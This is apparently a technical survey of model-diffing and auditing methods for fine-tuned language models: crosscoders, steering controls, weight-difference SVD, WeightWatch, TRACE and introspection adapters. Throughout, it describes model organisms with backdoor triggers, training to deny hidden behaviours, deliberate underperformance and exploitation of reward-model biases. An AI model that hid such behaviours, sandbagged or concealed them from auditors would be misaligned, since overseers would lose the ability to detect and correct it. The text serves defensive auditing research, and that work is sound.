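Comparing neurons directly avoids relying on a learned dictionary, which may be flawed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its starting model. These comparisons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in organisms with backdoors, emergent misalignment and preferences learned from unrelated data. The paper also reports that fine-tuning reused functions that neurons had acquired in pretraining, which fits the explanation of mirror features.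 However, the method works only when both models have the same architecture.

### Comparing models with different architectures

An investigator may not have the starting model, or may want to compare an unfamiliar model with a trusted one from another developer. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) introduces the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder for this purpose. Before training, its dictionary is divided into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. The crosscoder rebuilds each model's activations from that model's own features and the shared ones. A feature reserved for A can't be used to rebuild B's activations, so training doesn't push it to become shared.

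In an ordinary crosscoder, even the features most specific to one model still have a direction in the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained one on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and selected the 500 features most specific to Llama. Their average R was 0.89, so the Qwen direction was typically about an eighth as long as the Llama one. In the dedicated version, every reserved feature's direction in the other model has a length of exactly zero.

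The zero is part of the design, so it doesn't prove that a concept is unique. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, the dedicated version found more of the truly exclusive ones than an ordinary crosscoder but usually produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade for safety work, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. One comparison can flag thousands of features, most of which don't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour.

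The comparison of Llama with Qwen, and another between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, produced three main findings.

| Feature | Model | Effect of strengthening it | Effect of weakening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party alignment | Qwen3-8B and the DeepSeek model | Strongly pro-government statements | Franker answers about Tiananmen Square |
| American exceptionalism | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Assertions of American superiority | No notable effect |
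| Copyright refusal | GPT-OSS-20B | Refusal to give a peanut butter sandwich recipe | Attempts at protected text, mostly invented |

The copyright feature is the best evidence that the method can find something unexpected. Earlier research had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to look for political features, but they had not known about the difference in copyright refusals. An ordinary crosscoder trained on Llama and Qwen found only a broader, less exclusive version of the Communist Party feature. The dedicated crosscoder also found separate features for narratives about Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad.

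Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) reports that the Communist Party feature reappeared in all five test runs and American exceptionalism in four. The more specific Chinese narratives appeared in only two or three. Three of the runs reserved 5% of the dictionary for exclusive features and differed only in their random seed, while the other two reserved 1% and 3%. An investigator who trains a single crosscoder could therefore miss a real difference, and should be more confident in features that reappear across several runs.

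Llama may still have a concept even when the feature for it is reserved for Qwen. Llama can presumably describe the Communist Party's positions, but it has no single direction like the one that controls Qwen's answers. Anthropic states that the method does not determine where a feature came from, so it can't show whether the developer intended the behaviour.

The DeepSeek result shows why this matters for fine-tuned models. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B is a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek's reasoning traces. Its Communist Party feature could have come from Qwen, from the traces or from both, so finding it in both models is weaker support than finding it in two unrelated families. Comparing the model with the Qwen checkpoint it was trained from would be more informative, but the dedicated crosscoder can work poorly on such pairs. Jiralerspong and Bricken ran into mirror features in their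 preliminary comparisons of starting models with their fine-tunes.

### Testing whether a feature controls behaviour

A feature that is active on censored topics might control censorship, or it might only respond to text about China. Steering helps distinguish these cases. The investigator strengthens or weakens the feature while the model writes, keeps everything else fixed and looks for a change in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken suspected that some of their other features were only correlated with the behaviour and did not control it. A Qwen feature related to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, was interpretable, but steering it had no consistent effect.

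They steered the models with their main political features on 30 prompts and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate the answers. Strengthening the Chinese Communist Party feature in Qwen made its answers steadily more aligned with the party, and the answers stayed coherent. They also translated each feature into the other model, using a linear map trained separately from the crosscoder, but the translated features had almost no effect there. In another test, the steered Qwen still wrote about the Chinese Communist Party when prompted about other countries, so the feature did not represent propaganda in general.

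A change in behaviour after steering may have nothing to do with what the feature represents. Pushing an activation far enough in almost any direction disrupts a model, and a disrupted model often stops doing whatever it did before. The investigator therefore needs to repeat the experiment with random directions of the same length. Suppose that steering along a promising direction switches off a hidden behaviour in six of 16 models, and that 20 random directions each switch it off in between four and eight. The promising direction would then be no more effective than a random one.

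Harabor, Ye and colleagues used this control in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026) on 16 models of up to eight billion parameters, each with a backdoor, meaning a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. They derived a direction from six questions that Anthropic had used to build probes for such models, then tried to switch off the backdoors by steering along it. This worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking at least one of them.

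Given this result, investigators shouldn't assume that a probe that predicts a behaviour well can also control it, because the model may use a different direction to produce the behaviour. Harabor and colleagues had more success with a direction built from the trigger, but an investigator who knew the trigger would already have solved most of the problem. They also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers, so experimenters should read those answers as well as the test scores.

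Random directions can also be too weak a control, because a network responds to only some directions in its activations and a random vector may lie mostly along the others. Minder and colleagues therefore used the difference between the model's activations on two randomly chosen tokens from chat data. This vector is still random, but it probably lies along directions to which the model responds. In their tests, it usually had little effect, though more than an ordinary random vector. Using both controls would make a positive result more convincing.

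The control matters most when steering makes a behaviour disappear, because general damage to the model can do that too. Damage is an unlikely explanation when steering produces something specific and coherent, such as praise for the Communist Party in reply to a question about another country. If a model has a backdoor and the investigator doesn't know the trigger, there is no visible behaviour to suppress, so the only option is the harder test of producing the behaviour by steering. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark of detection methods, found that some techniques could flag a poisoned model but none reliably revealed the backdoor.

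## Analysing the weight difference

The methods described so far all depend on the text the investigator gives the models. If none of that text brings out a behaviour, the answers, token probabilities and activations may show no sign of it. An investigator with both sets of weights can compute the weight difference ΔW by subtraction, without using any text. But ΔW is hard to interpret because it consists of millions or billions of unlabelled numbers.

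### Where the weights changed, and by how much

Each layer of a model contains several weight matrices, and ΔW has one difference matrix for each of them. The usual measure of a matrix's size is its Frobenius norm, ‖ΔW‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Adding up the norms in layer ℓ and dividing by the total for the whole model gives that layer's share of the change:

p(ℓ) = Σ (norms in layer ℓ) / Σ (norms in all layers)

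This profile shows which parts of the model fine-tuning left unchanged. If ΔW is zero except in the last five layers, the developer probably froze the other layers. If it is zero everywhere, the supposedly fine-tuned model is the base model under a new name.

The size of ΔW is much less informative about behaviour, because it grows with the length of training whatever the model is learning. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B by direct preference optimisation with the preferences reversed, so that some versions learned to favour harmful answers and others unhelpful ones. After the same number of training steps, ΔW was the same size in both kinds. In a pilot with six fine-tunes, a classifier that used only size to tell them apart had an AUC of 0.275, while measures of the shape of ΔW had an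 AUC of 1. AUC is the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

Six fine-tunes are too few to make either figure precise, but a larger study supports the same conclusion. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to identify fine-tunes that had learned to comply with harmful requests. The size of ΔW alone gave AUCs of 0.64 to 0.74 in four kinds of test, while a method based on its direction gave 0.91 to 1.

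Size and layer profile may still hold clues to the subject of the training data. Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, made 36 fine-tunes of a small Qwen model from 18 datasets about medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text or fiction. Rane then tested a classifier on fine-tunes whose datasets had been left out of its training. It identified the subject correctly 42% of the time from summaries of ΔW, 61% from activations and 64% from the model's answers, compared with 20% for guessing. With so few datasets, the 95% interval for the 42% runs from 19% to 64%, so the weight summaries may have been no better than guessing. The summaries also depended on the LoRA settings. A classifier trained on rank-16 fine-tunes labelled all five rank-64 ones as medical.

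The classifier did much better with the same summaries when it had an example of another fine-tune on the same dataset. It then named the dataset correctly every time, even when the two fine-tunes had been trained on mostly different examples from it. An investigator who suspects a particular dataset could therefore train a model on it and compare the results. But Rane kept the rest of the training recipe almost constant, and an investigator would have to guess it.

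### Singular value decomposition

Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into separate directions and ranks them by how much each contributes:

ΔW = UΣVᵀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each vᵢ is a direction of length one in the matrix's input space, and each uᵢ is a direction of length one in its output space. The vᵢ are at right angles to one another, and so are the uᵢ. The singular value σᵢ measures how strongly ΔW converts input along vᵢ into output along uᵢ. The singular values are ordered from largest to smallest.

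Suppose ΔW is a two-by-two matrix with rows (1.6, 1.4) and (1.4, 1.6). The four entries are about the same size, but the matrix affects some inputs much more than others. It maps (1, 1) to (3, 3), which is three times as long, and (1, −1) to (0.2, −0.2), which is a fifth as long. The singular values are therefore 3 and 0.2. Their squares add up to 9.04, the same as the squares of the four entries, so the direction with singular value 3 accounts for 9/9.04, or 99.6%, of the squared change. Keeping only that direction gives a matrix with 1.5 in every position, which is close to the original.

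The stable rank, ‖ΔW‖²/σ₁², is a common measure of this concentration. It is 1.004 in the example and would be 2 if the two singular values were equal. Stable rank was one of the shape measures that separated Paul's fine-tunes.

The decomposition also shows how ΔW affects the model. When an activation a enters the matrix, fine-tuning changes the output by

ΔWa = Σᵢ σᵢ(vᵢ · a)uᵢ

A direction with a large singular value therefore has a large effect only when the activation points along vᵢ. Activations on ordinary text might almost never point that way, so the weights could encode a strong response to a secret trigger without affecting everyday answers.

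### What LoRA's rank limit implies

Because LoRA limits ΔW = BA to rank r, at most r of its singular values are above zero. For the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with r = 16 described earlier, at least 4,080 of the 4,096 singular values are zero. This low rank follows from the method and doesn't show that the model learned something simple. But it can reveal that LoRA was used, even if the developer has merged the update into the full weights, because the singular values of ΔW will still drop to zero after the sixteenth, apart from rounding error.

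How the change is distributed within the rank limit is more informative. A rank-16 update could be spread evenly over 16 directions, with a stable rank of 16, or be concentrated almost entirely in one. Investigators should compare the product BA rather than the two factors, because many pairs of factors give the same ΔW, as Bao and colleagues explain. For example, doubling every number in B and halving every number in A leaves the model unchanged.

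Full fine-tuning has no such limit, but its effects can still be concentrated. In *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2025) fully fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on commonsense questions and compared the singular value decompositions of its weights before and after. The largest singular values grew, while the rest hardly changed. The leading directions ended up almost at right angles to their old counterparts, and the lesser ones mostly stayed the same. They matched directions by their place in the ranking, so a direction that only moved in the ranking would look new. Even so, the result suggests that a few leading directions are a sensible place to start with a full fine-tune as well.

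### WeightWatch

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) introduced WeightWatch, a tool that treats the leading directions of ΔW as signs of newly learned behaviour. Each layer of a language model has an attention block, which carries information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. WeightWatch decomposes ΔW for the final matrix of each block because these matrices write directly into the model's activations. It keeps the top 20 output directions from each matrix, or 40 per layer.

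The investigator then runs the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and compares the activation h at every token with each direction u:

cos(h, u) = (h · u) / (‖h‖‖u‖)

This cosine similarity is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. WeightWatch records the lowest and highest value for each direction, flags any later conversation whose value falls outside that range, and then widens the range to include it. Suppose the values for one direction have stayed between −0.10 and 0.15 over 50,000 conversations, and a prompt containing an odd string of letters then reaches 0.40. The investigator now has a direction that fine-tuning changed and an input that activates it unusually strongly.

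Probes and sparse autoencoders usually need examples of a behaviour before they can represent it, and nobody outside the developer has examples of a secret trigger. WeightWatch finds its directions without such examples. However, it can't flag a trigger until someone types it, which is a bigger limitation when auditing a model before release than when monitoring one in use.

### Planted triggers and forgotten topics

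Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on versions of Llama 2 7B that complied with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. In eight of the nine combinations of training method and trigger type they tested, WeightWatch had flagged, by the end of the model's answer, 93% to 100% of the conversations containing the trigger and fewer than 1% of ordinary ones.

In the remaining combination, WeightWatch flagged only 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect this was because two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations. When they used three rarer strings instead, the share flagged before the model began its answer rose from 27% to 53%, but the share flagged by the end rose only to 70%, so common trigger words are at most part of the explanation. Training data quality also mattered. In an earlier round, poor data produced less coherent models, and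 WeightWatch caught only 56% of uses of one type of trigger.

The direction of the change was again more useful than its size. On five models with triggers planted during reinforcement learning, WeightWatch caught at least 98.7% of triggered requests. A measure of only how far fine-tuning had moved the activations caught between 11.5% and 97.4%, depending on the model. Safety training had also moved the activations on harmful requests, so a large movement didn't distinguish a trigger from an ordinary harmful request.

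Other tests used models that developers had trained to "unlearn" a topic. WeightWatch flagged 91% of questions about Harry Potter for a model trained to forget the books, and 95% of harmful questions for a model trained to break down on harmful content. It flagged only 36% of questions on the relevant topics for a model trained to forget dangerous biology and cybersecurity.

Zhong and Raghunathan also tried a test closer to an audit. They ran the models on general conversations and examined the ones that produced the highest and lowest values. For the model trained to forget Harry Potter, 94 of these conversations mentioned him, compared with at most four for each of five other models. A direction in ΔW can show that fine-tuning changed how a model handles a topic, but an investigator has to read the output to find out what changed. Someone who saw only the topic here might conclude that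 the model was a chatbot built for fans, but in one answer it wrote of the "Hogwarts School of Magiccraft", which suggests the opposite.

WeightWatch needs the starting model. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the fine-tuned weights alone, they caught every trigger in two of the five reinforcement-learning models, but in another they flagged 7% of triggered requests and 10% of ordinary conversations, which made the flags useless for detecting triggers. The method also assumes that the internal dimensions of the two models are in the same order. If someone has rearranged them, the subtraction is meaningless, but an investigator who checks the size of ΔW should notice that it is far too large.

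### Training emphases in OLMo, Qwen and Llama

Zhong and Raghunathan then compared three released assistants, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with their pretrained versions. They ran the same million conversations through each assistant. For each direction, GPT-5.1 read ten conversations with very high values and ten with very low ones, and summarised each group in at most ten words. The table shows the share of directions whose summaries contained certain keywords.

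| Keyword | OLMo | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.6% | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Math or formula | 1.5% | 2.1% | 5.3% |
| Translation | 3.6% | 7.7% | 2.0% |
| Emoji | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Politics | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Midjourney (an image generator) | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Some of these differences matched the models' behaviour. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Qwen's higher rate is consistent with the table, but OLMo used emojis four times as often as Llama without having more emoji directions. The test also compared the assistants only with each other, so it can't show that fine-tuning caused Qwen's frequent emoji use.

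OLMo allows a stricter check because its training data are public. Zhong and Raghunathan had a language model classify about 3,000 examples from each of two datasets used in OLMo's post-training.

| Topic | Share of the two datasets | Directions found |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 5.6% and 7.3% | 37 |
| Refusals | 1.1% and 0.5% | 16 |
| Mathematics | 7.7% and 4.8% | 15 |
| Poems | 1.0% and 1.3% | 3 |
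| Midjourney | 0.1% and 0.1% | 3 |
| Marketing | 5.8% and 3.7% | 2 |
| Emojis | 0.1% and 0.1% | 1 |
| Politics | 3.7% and 1.7% | 0 |

The data confirm the surprising finding that OLMo had trained on prompts for Midjourney, although these made up only 0.1% of the sample, or three or four examples. The data also fit the small number of directions for emojis and poems. But the number of directions for a topic is a poor guide to its share of the data. Refusals made up about 1% of the examples and had 16 directions, while politics made up as much as 3.7% and had none.

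Zhong and Raghunathan reply that training on a topic doesn't always change behaviour much. OLMo was trained on a lot of mathematics data but solved only 8.5% of the problems in a school mathematics test, compared with 80.6% for a Llama model of similar size. This is a reasonable defence of the method as a way to find changed behaviour, but it also means that an investigator can't infer that a topic was missing from the data just because no direction relates to it.

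Another possible explanation for the Midjourney finding is that prompts for image generators are strings of visual descriptions, so unlike most conversation that they could produce extreme values along many directions, including ones unrelated to the training. The two models trained to unlearn dangerous content also had a few Midjourney prompts among their extreme conversations, eight in one and six in the other. OLMo had 83, so this probably doesn't explain all of them. Measuring the same conversations along random directions would show how many to expect by chance.

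The short summaries can also leave out a finding. For one direction in Llama, two of the ten conversations were about Chinese politics, and the others ranged from programming to a Japanese menu. The ten-word summary mentioned only that the text broke off mid-sentence. An investigator looking for a rare topic should read the conversations, not just the summaries.

### How many false alarms to expect

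Zhong and Raghunathan prove a limit on how often WeightWatch will flag ordinary conversations. Suppose it has processed n − 1 conversations and receives another from the same source. Each of the n conversations is equally likely to have the highest value along a given direction, so the new one has a 1/n chance of exceeding the old maximum. It has the same chance of falling below the old minimum. The chance of a false alarm is therefore 2/n for one direction, and for t directions it is at most about

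2t/n

With 40 directions in each of 32 layers, t is 1,280 and the bound is 2,560/n. It guarantees a false-alarm rate under 1% only after 256,000 conversations. Zhong and Raghunathan leave out the last three layers, which lowers the number of conversations needed, but keep separate ranges for the user's and the assistant's tokens, which raises it.

The observed rates were much lower than the bound. On Llama 3.1 8B, the share of conversations flagged was roughly between 200/n and 500/n, reaching 1% after 20,000 to 50,000 conversations. The bound adds up the chances for all directions as though each false alarm broke only one range, but a conversation in a rare language or full of odd symbols probably breaks many ranges at once and still counts as one false alarm.

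The proof requires new conversations to resemble the ones used to set the ranges. If a company sets the ranges on English customer-service chats and then uses the model for Korean contracts, the guarantee no longer applies. Even a 1% false-alarm rate can make most flags false when triggers are rare. If 100 of a million conversations contain a trigger, that rate would produce about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in 100 would be real.

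### Keeping only the dominant direction

WeightWatch uses the directions of ΔW to find unusual inputs. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at an ICML workshop in 2026, instead alters the model and questions it. In this method, called rank truncation, the investigator replaces each matrix of ΔW with its dominant part, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, and adds the result to the starting model. In the two-by-two example, the dominant part is the matrix of 1.5s.

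The test used *AuditBench*, whose models Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had also trained not to admit to their hidden behaviours. The hope was that the dominant direction held the behaviour and the weaker ones held the training to deny it. *svd on weight differences for model auditing*, a longer account of the method, reports that most of one model's difference matrices had stable ranks between 1 and 2, so a single direction carried much of the change in each.

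The experimenters asked each truncated model 15 questions that invited it to confess any unusual traits. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the attempt counted as a success if any guess was right. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Before truncation it answered the questions with generalities about hedging, but afterwards it said it might be too agreeable with people who claimed certain professional affiliations.

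Success depended on how the model had learned its behaviour. Truncation succeeded in 85% to 98% of attempts on models trained by synthetic document fine-tuning, but in only 18% to 38% of attempts on those trained by transcript distillation. Ordinary prompting, without truncation, succeeded about 40% of the time on the distilled models.

Part of the gap may arise because the questions ask models to admit to the behaviour. Synthetic documents describe the behaviour in words, so a model trained on them can repeat the description when asked. Before being trained to deny the behaviour, those models admitted to it 59% of the time, compared with 10.5% for the distilled models. A distilled model would therefore still rarely admit to it even if truncation completely removed the denial training. Testing whether the model performs the behaviour would be fairer. The distilled models also had higher stable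 ranks, so their dominant direction may have held less of the behaviour.

The results also don't prove that the behaviour and the denial lie in separate directions. Truncation reduces the norm of ΔW as well as its rank, and the smaller norm alone could weaken the denial. Scaling all of ΔW down to the same norm would be a useful control. If the models then admitted the behaviour just as readily, the smaller norm would be enough to explain the admissions, without any special role for the dominant direction.

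A model with many hidden behaviours needs more than one direction. The method was also tried on the Diff Mining test's Llama model, which had learned 52 false claims about reward models. GPT-5 identified none of the claims with one direction, and three claims with either two or three directions. It did not suggest that reward models were involved until three directions were used. Investigators should therefore try several cut-offs, perhaps starting from the stable rank.

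Truncation can also discard the side effects of fine-tuning that an investigator is looking for. *Shortcuts in the Tail* examines fine-tuned classifiers that had learned shortcuts, meaning superficial cues that happen to predict the right answer in the training data. Keeping only the leading directions of ΔW reduced the models' reliance on shortcuts and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. Keeping random directions or the weakest ones did not explain the result. In these models, the intended skill lay mainly in the leading directions and the shortcuts mainly in the weaker ones.

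### Contrastive weight vectors

The methods above interpret the unknown fine-tune's directions. An investigator who already suspects a trait can instead make reference fine-tunes with that trait and check whether the unknown one resembles them.

This relies on weight arithmetic, which treats the whole of ΔW as one long vector that can be added, subtracted and compared. Zhong and Raghunathan recount earlier work by Ilharco and colleagues, who used such differences to strengthen or suppress what a model had learned. But a single ΔW mixes the trait with everything else in the training, such as the format and length of the examples. A contrastive weight vector removes much of this by using two fine-tunes of the same starting model, one trained towards a trait and one towards its opposite:

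w = ΔW₊ − ΔW₋

Suppose ΔW has only two numbers, one for the format of the answers and one for flattery. The fine-tune trained to flatter has ΔW₊ = (5, 2), and the one trained to be blunt has ΔW₋ = (5, −2). Subtracting the second from the first cancels the shared change in format and leaves w = (0, 4). The investigator uses cosine similarity to compare two unknown fine-tunes with the references.

| Unknown fine-tune | Similarity to ΔW₊ | Similarity to w |
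|---|---|---|
| (6, 1), slightly flattering | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| (6, −1), slightly blunt | 0.85 | −0.16 |

Both look similar to the flattering reference because all three learned the same format. Only the contrastive vector puts the first two on opposite sides of zero.

Researchers have tried this on fine-tunes with emergent misalignment, using a vector built from "evil" answers and their opposite. With a few exceptions, fine-tunes on data known to cause emergent misalignment were more similar to the vector than control fine-tunes. The comparison needed no example of the unknown model misbehaving, which is useful if the misbehaviour is rare. It worked better with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

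Even a small cosine similarity can be meaningful in real models. Two random vectors with ten million numbers each typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.0003, so 0.05 would be far above chance. But fine-tunes of the same model may share changes unrelated to the trait, so harmless fine-tunes are a better baseline than random vectors. The comparison also gives only a single number for a trait the investigator already had in mind. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences*, Goel and colleagues instead use adapters to turn ΔW into a description in words.

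### Placing an unknown fine-tune among known ones

Bao and colleagues use several references at once to detect training towards harmful compliance. Their method, TRACE, averages the ΔWs of fine-tunes that learned to comply with harmful requests to get a vector μ_H. It makes a second vector, μ_N, from fine-tunes that learned to refuse such requests or to do harmless tasks. It then finds the combination of the two, with no negative amounts, that comes closest to the unknown ΔW:

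ΔW ≈ aμ_H + bμ_N

score = a / (a + b)

If the best fit has a = 0.3 and b = 0.9, the score is 0.25. This doesn't mean that a quarter of the training examples were harmful. Changing the training settings can shift the scores, but fine-tunes with more harmful data still tend to score higher. Ranking several fine-tunes by score is therefore safer than applying a fixed cut-off.

The most informative test compared pairs of models fine-tuned on the same prompts in the same order. One model in each pair learned to comply with the harmful prompts and the other learned to refuse them. TRACE separated the two groups with an average AUC of 0.99 across four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Since the prompts were identical, the score must reflect how the models learned to respond, and not merely the topic. When Bao and colleagues attacked the models with adversarial prompts, models with higher scores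 also tended to give more harmful answers, although the strength of this correlation varied between models.

An adapted version of WeightWatch did little better than guessing in the same comparison, with an average AUC of 0.57. This is weak evidence against WeightWatch itself, because the fine-tunes changed only the attention query and value matrices, not the ones WeightWatch normally examines.

TRACE detects only what its references cover. On models that became toxic after a trigger, its AUC was 0.23, so it usually rated them less harmful than the clean models. Adding references with that kind of trigger raised the AUC to 0.72. Paul found a worse failure across training methods. A classifier trained on fine-tunes made by preference optimisation rated every adapter built directly from activation differences as healthier than every harmful or unhelpful fine-tune it was trained on, though these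 adapters were too damaged to write coherent text. A low score therefore can't show that an unknown model is harmless unless the references include the kind of training it might have had.

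## Models that describe their own fine-tuning

The simplest way to find out what a model was tuned for is to ask it. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples that showed a tendency without naming it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that one model, which had learned to make risky decisions, answered "Risk-seeking" when asked to describe its predisposition in choosing between two lotteries.

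A model could easily guess the right answer to such a question. The same account describes a harder test by Plunkett and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using randomly generated weights for the attributes of each option. The models then reported those weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices.

These self-reports may need only a simple change inside the model. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) produced them with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter. They then reproduced nearly all of the adapter's effect on behaviour with one steering vector. If fine-tuning pushes activations in the same direction whatever the prompt, it also does so when the model answers a question about itself.

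That explanation predicts that self-reports will work poorly for behaviour that appears only after a trigger, because the push may be missing when the investigator asks. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, say that earlier work found self-reports severely limited in such cases. Plain questions can also fail without a trigger. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B yes-or-no questions, such as whether it had been trained to exploit the biases of reward models. The answers were unreliable both for the original model and for a version fine-tuned to have a hidden objective of that kind.

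### Diff Interpretation Tuning

Goel and colleagues train models to answer such questions better. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, starts with many fine-tunes M₁ … Mₙ of one starting model, each with a known change. The researchers pair each fine-tune with a question qᵢ, such as "What topic were you trained on?", and its true answer yᵢ. They then add the same LoRA adapter, A, to every fine-tune and adjust only A to minimise

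L(A) = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ log P(yᵢₜ | qᵢ, yᵢ₁…yᵢ,ₜ₋₁; Mᵢ + A)

This is the usual supervised loss, averaged over models. The question is always the same, so the adapter can succeed only by making the answer depend on each model's weight difference. The investigator then adds the trained adapter to a fine-tuned model that was not used to train the adapter and asks the same question.

For the first test, Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 of the models that bring up a hidden topic only after a code, then tested it on another 100. The second test used models that had each been trained on 100 invented news stories about one event, such as a dragon boat race in Vancouver. The adapter had to produce a headline that none of the stories contained. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5. These are the averages for Qwen3-4B.

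| Method | Hidden topic | News headline |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question, no adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| Adapter trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Adapter trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |

Without the code, the adapter did about as well on hidden topics as another language model that read the fine-tune's answers to 20 questions, each prefixed with the correct code. On news, it beat a baseline that asked the fine-tune for a story and summarised it, partly because the summaries lost marks for details that weren't in the headline.

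Each adapter was almost useless on the other task. This is a serious limitation, because an investigator with an undocumented model doesn't know which kind of change to expect. Goel and colleagues blame the lack of variety in their training data.

The method also failed to find triggers. When Goel and colleagues retrained the adapter to report the three-digit code instead of the topic, the adapter reported none of 100 codes correctly on any of five models. They suggest that a model can recognise the right code without holding it in a form it can report, much as a program can check a password without storing it.

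A reader on LessWrong objected that the triggers in Goel and colleagues' paper were all alike, so the adapter might be imitating the trigger and naming whatever came up. The adapter still scored 4.58 when the trigger was an invisible character at a random place in the message, which counts against the narrowest version of this objection. But those models were also easier to interpret, since asking 20 ordinary questions scored 2.31 on them and only 1.38 on the original models.

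### Introspection adapters

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, applied the same idea to larger models and much more varied fine-tunes, including ones with odd habits, backdoors and harmful roles. They also added a second training stage that used direct preference optimisation to favour accurate reports over invented ones. Model size mattered most. On new behaviours of familiar kinds, accuracy rose from 37.7% with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 77.3% with a 14-billion-parameter one. Without the adapter, accuracy stayed below 10% at every size.

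They then tried adapters for Llama 3.3 70B on models unlike those in the training set.

| Models tested | Result with the adapter | What the reports missed |
|---|---|---|
| AuditBench's 56 models | Investigator agent succeeded 59% of the time, against 53% with the next-best tool | Six models never described their behaviour |
| Nine models that answer harmful requests in cipher | 57.8% success, with seven models identified at least once | The cipher |
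| One model trained to exploit 52 supposed biases of reward models | 16 admitted, against two without the adapter | The overall aim of pleasing reward models |
| Two models that underperform on purpose | 33.0% of answers claimed this, against 15.8% for similar AuditBench models | The actual conditions for underperforming |

The AuditBench result is impressive because the models had been trained not to confess, although the agent had ten guesses and needed only one to be right. The third row shows that a model can report many separate behaviours without stating the target that connects them. The last row is weaker evidence because Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless Llama fine-tunes for comparison, and the adapter may have reacted to some incidental resemblance to the models it was trained on.

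Even when a model's report is accurate, the behaviour it describes may predate the latest fine-tune. Shenoy and colleagues used two AuditBench models as starting models and trained new adapters on fine-tunes of them. They never trained the adapters to report the starting models' hidden behaviours. With the adapters, the models still reported those behaviours in 8% and 10% of answers, up from none. An investigator should therefore run the adapter on the starting model too.

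False reports are the bigger problem. When an adapter is applied to a model with none of the behaviours the adapter learned to report, it tends to describe behaviours from its training set. The choice of training set also affects accuracy. Adding harmless role-play models to it cut the average rate of correct reports on AuditBench from 40.5% to 25.6%, though the models under test hadn't changed.

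Kutsyk and Zieliński found the same problem in an adapter for Qwen3-14B. For a model that habitually inserted French phrases, the adapter described the habit on every test prompt, where a prompt counted as a success if any of five answers was right. It never succeeded for a model that switched entirely to French after a secret marker, and at least 99% of its answers confidently described some other behaviour. The first result may not be a fair test, because the French-phrase model was in the adapter's likely training set, which Kutsyk and Zieliński reconstructed.

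Their alternative, which trains a separate adapter for each model being audited, reduced false reports from 59% of answers to 29%. It needs the fine-tuning data, though, so it is more useful to a developer checking what a model learned than to someone who received the model without documentation.

Memorisation explains part of the weakness. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, found that an adapter trained on 520 models had nearly memorised them within 300 steps, after which its reports on AuditBench got slightly worse. They created extra training examples by averaging the weights of two fine-tunes and combining their descriptions. This raised the share of correct reports by 4.7 percentage points, from roughly 15% to 20%. The gain was only 0.36 points on the hardest group, models trained on synthetic documents and then trained by a preference method not to confess. Averaging can't produce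 a kind of behaviour that none of the original models had.

### Asking a second model

With an activation oracle, the investigator questions a second model, so the model under audit doesn't have to describe itself. In Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), *Activation Oracles*, the oracle is a copy of the starting model with its own LoRA adapter. Its prompt contains a question and a row of placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation v from the model under audit to the oracle's own activation h, after scaling v to the same length:

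h_new = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Each oracle was trained on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a system prompt, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words before or after the text that produced the activations. None of the activations came from a fine-tuned model, so training did not require a set of model organisms.

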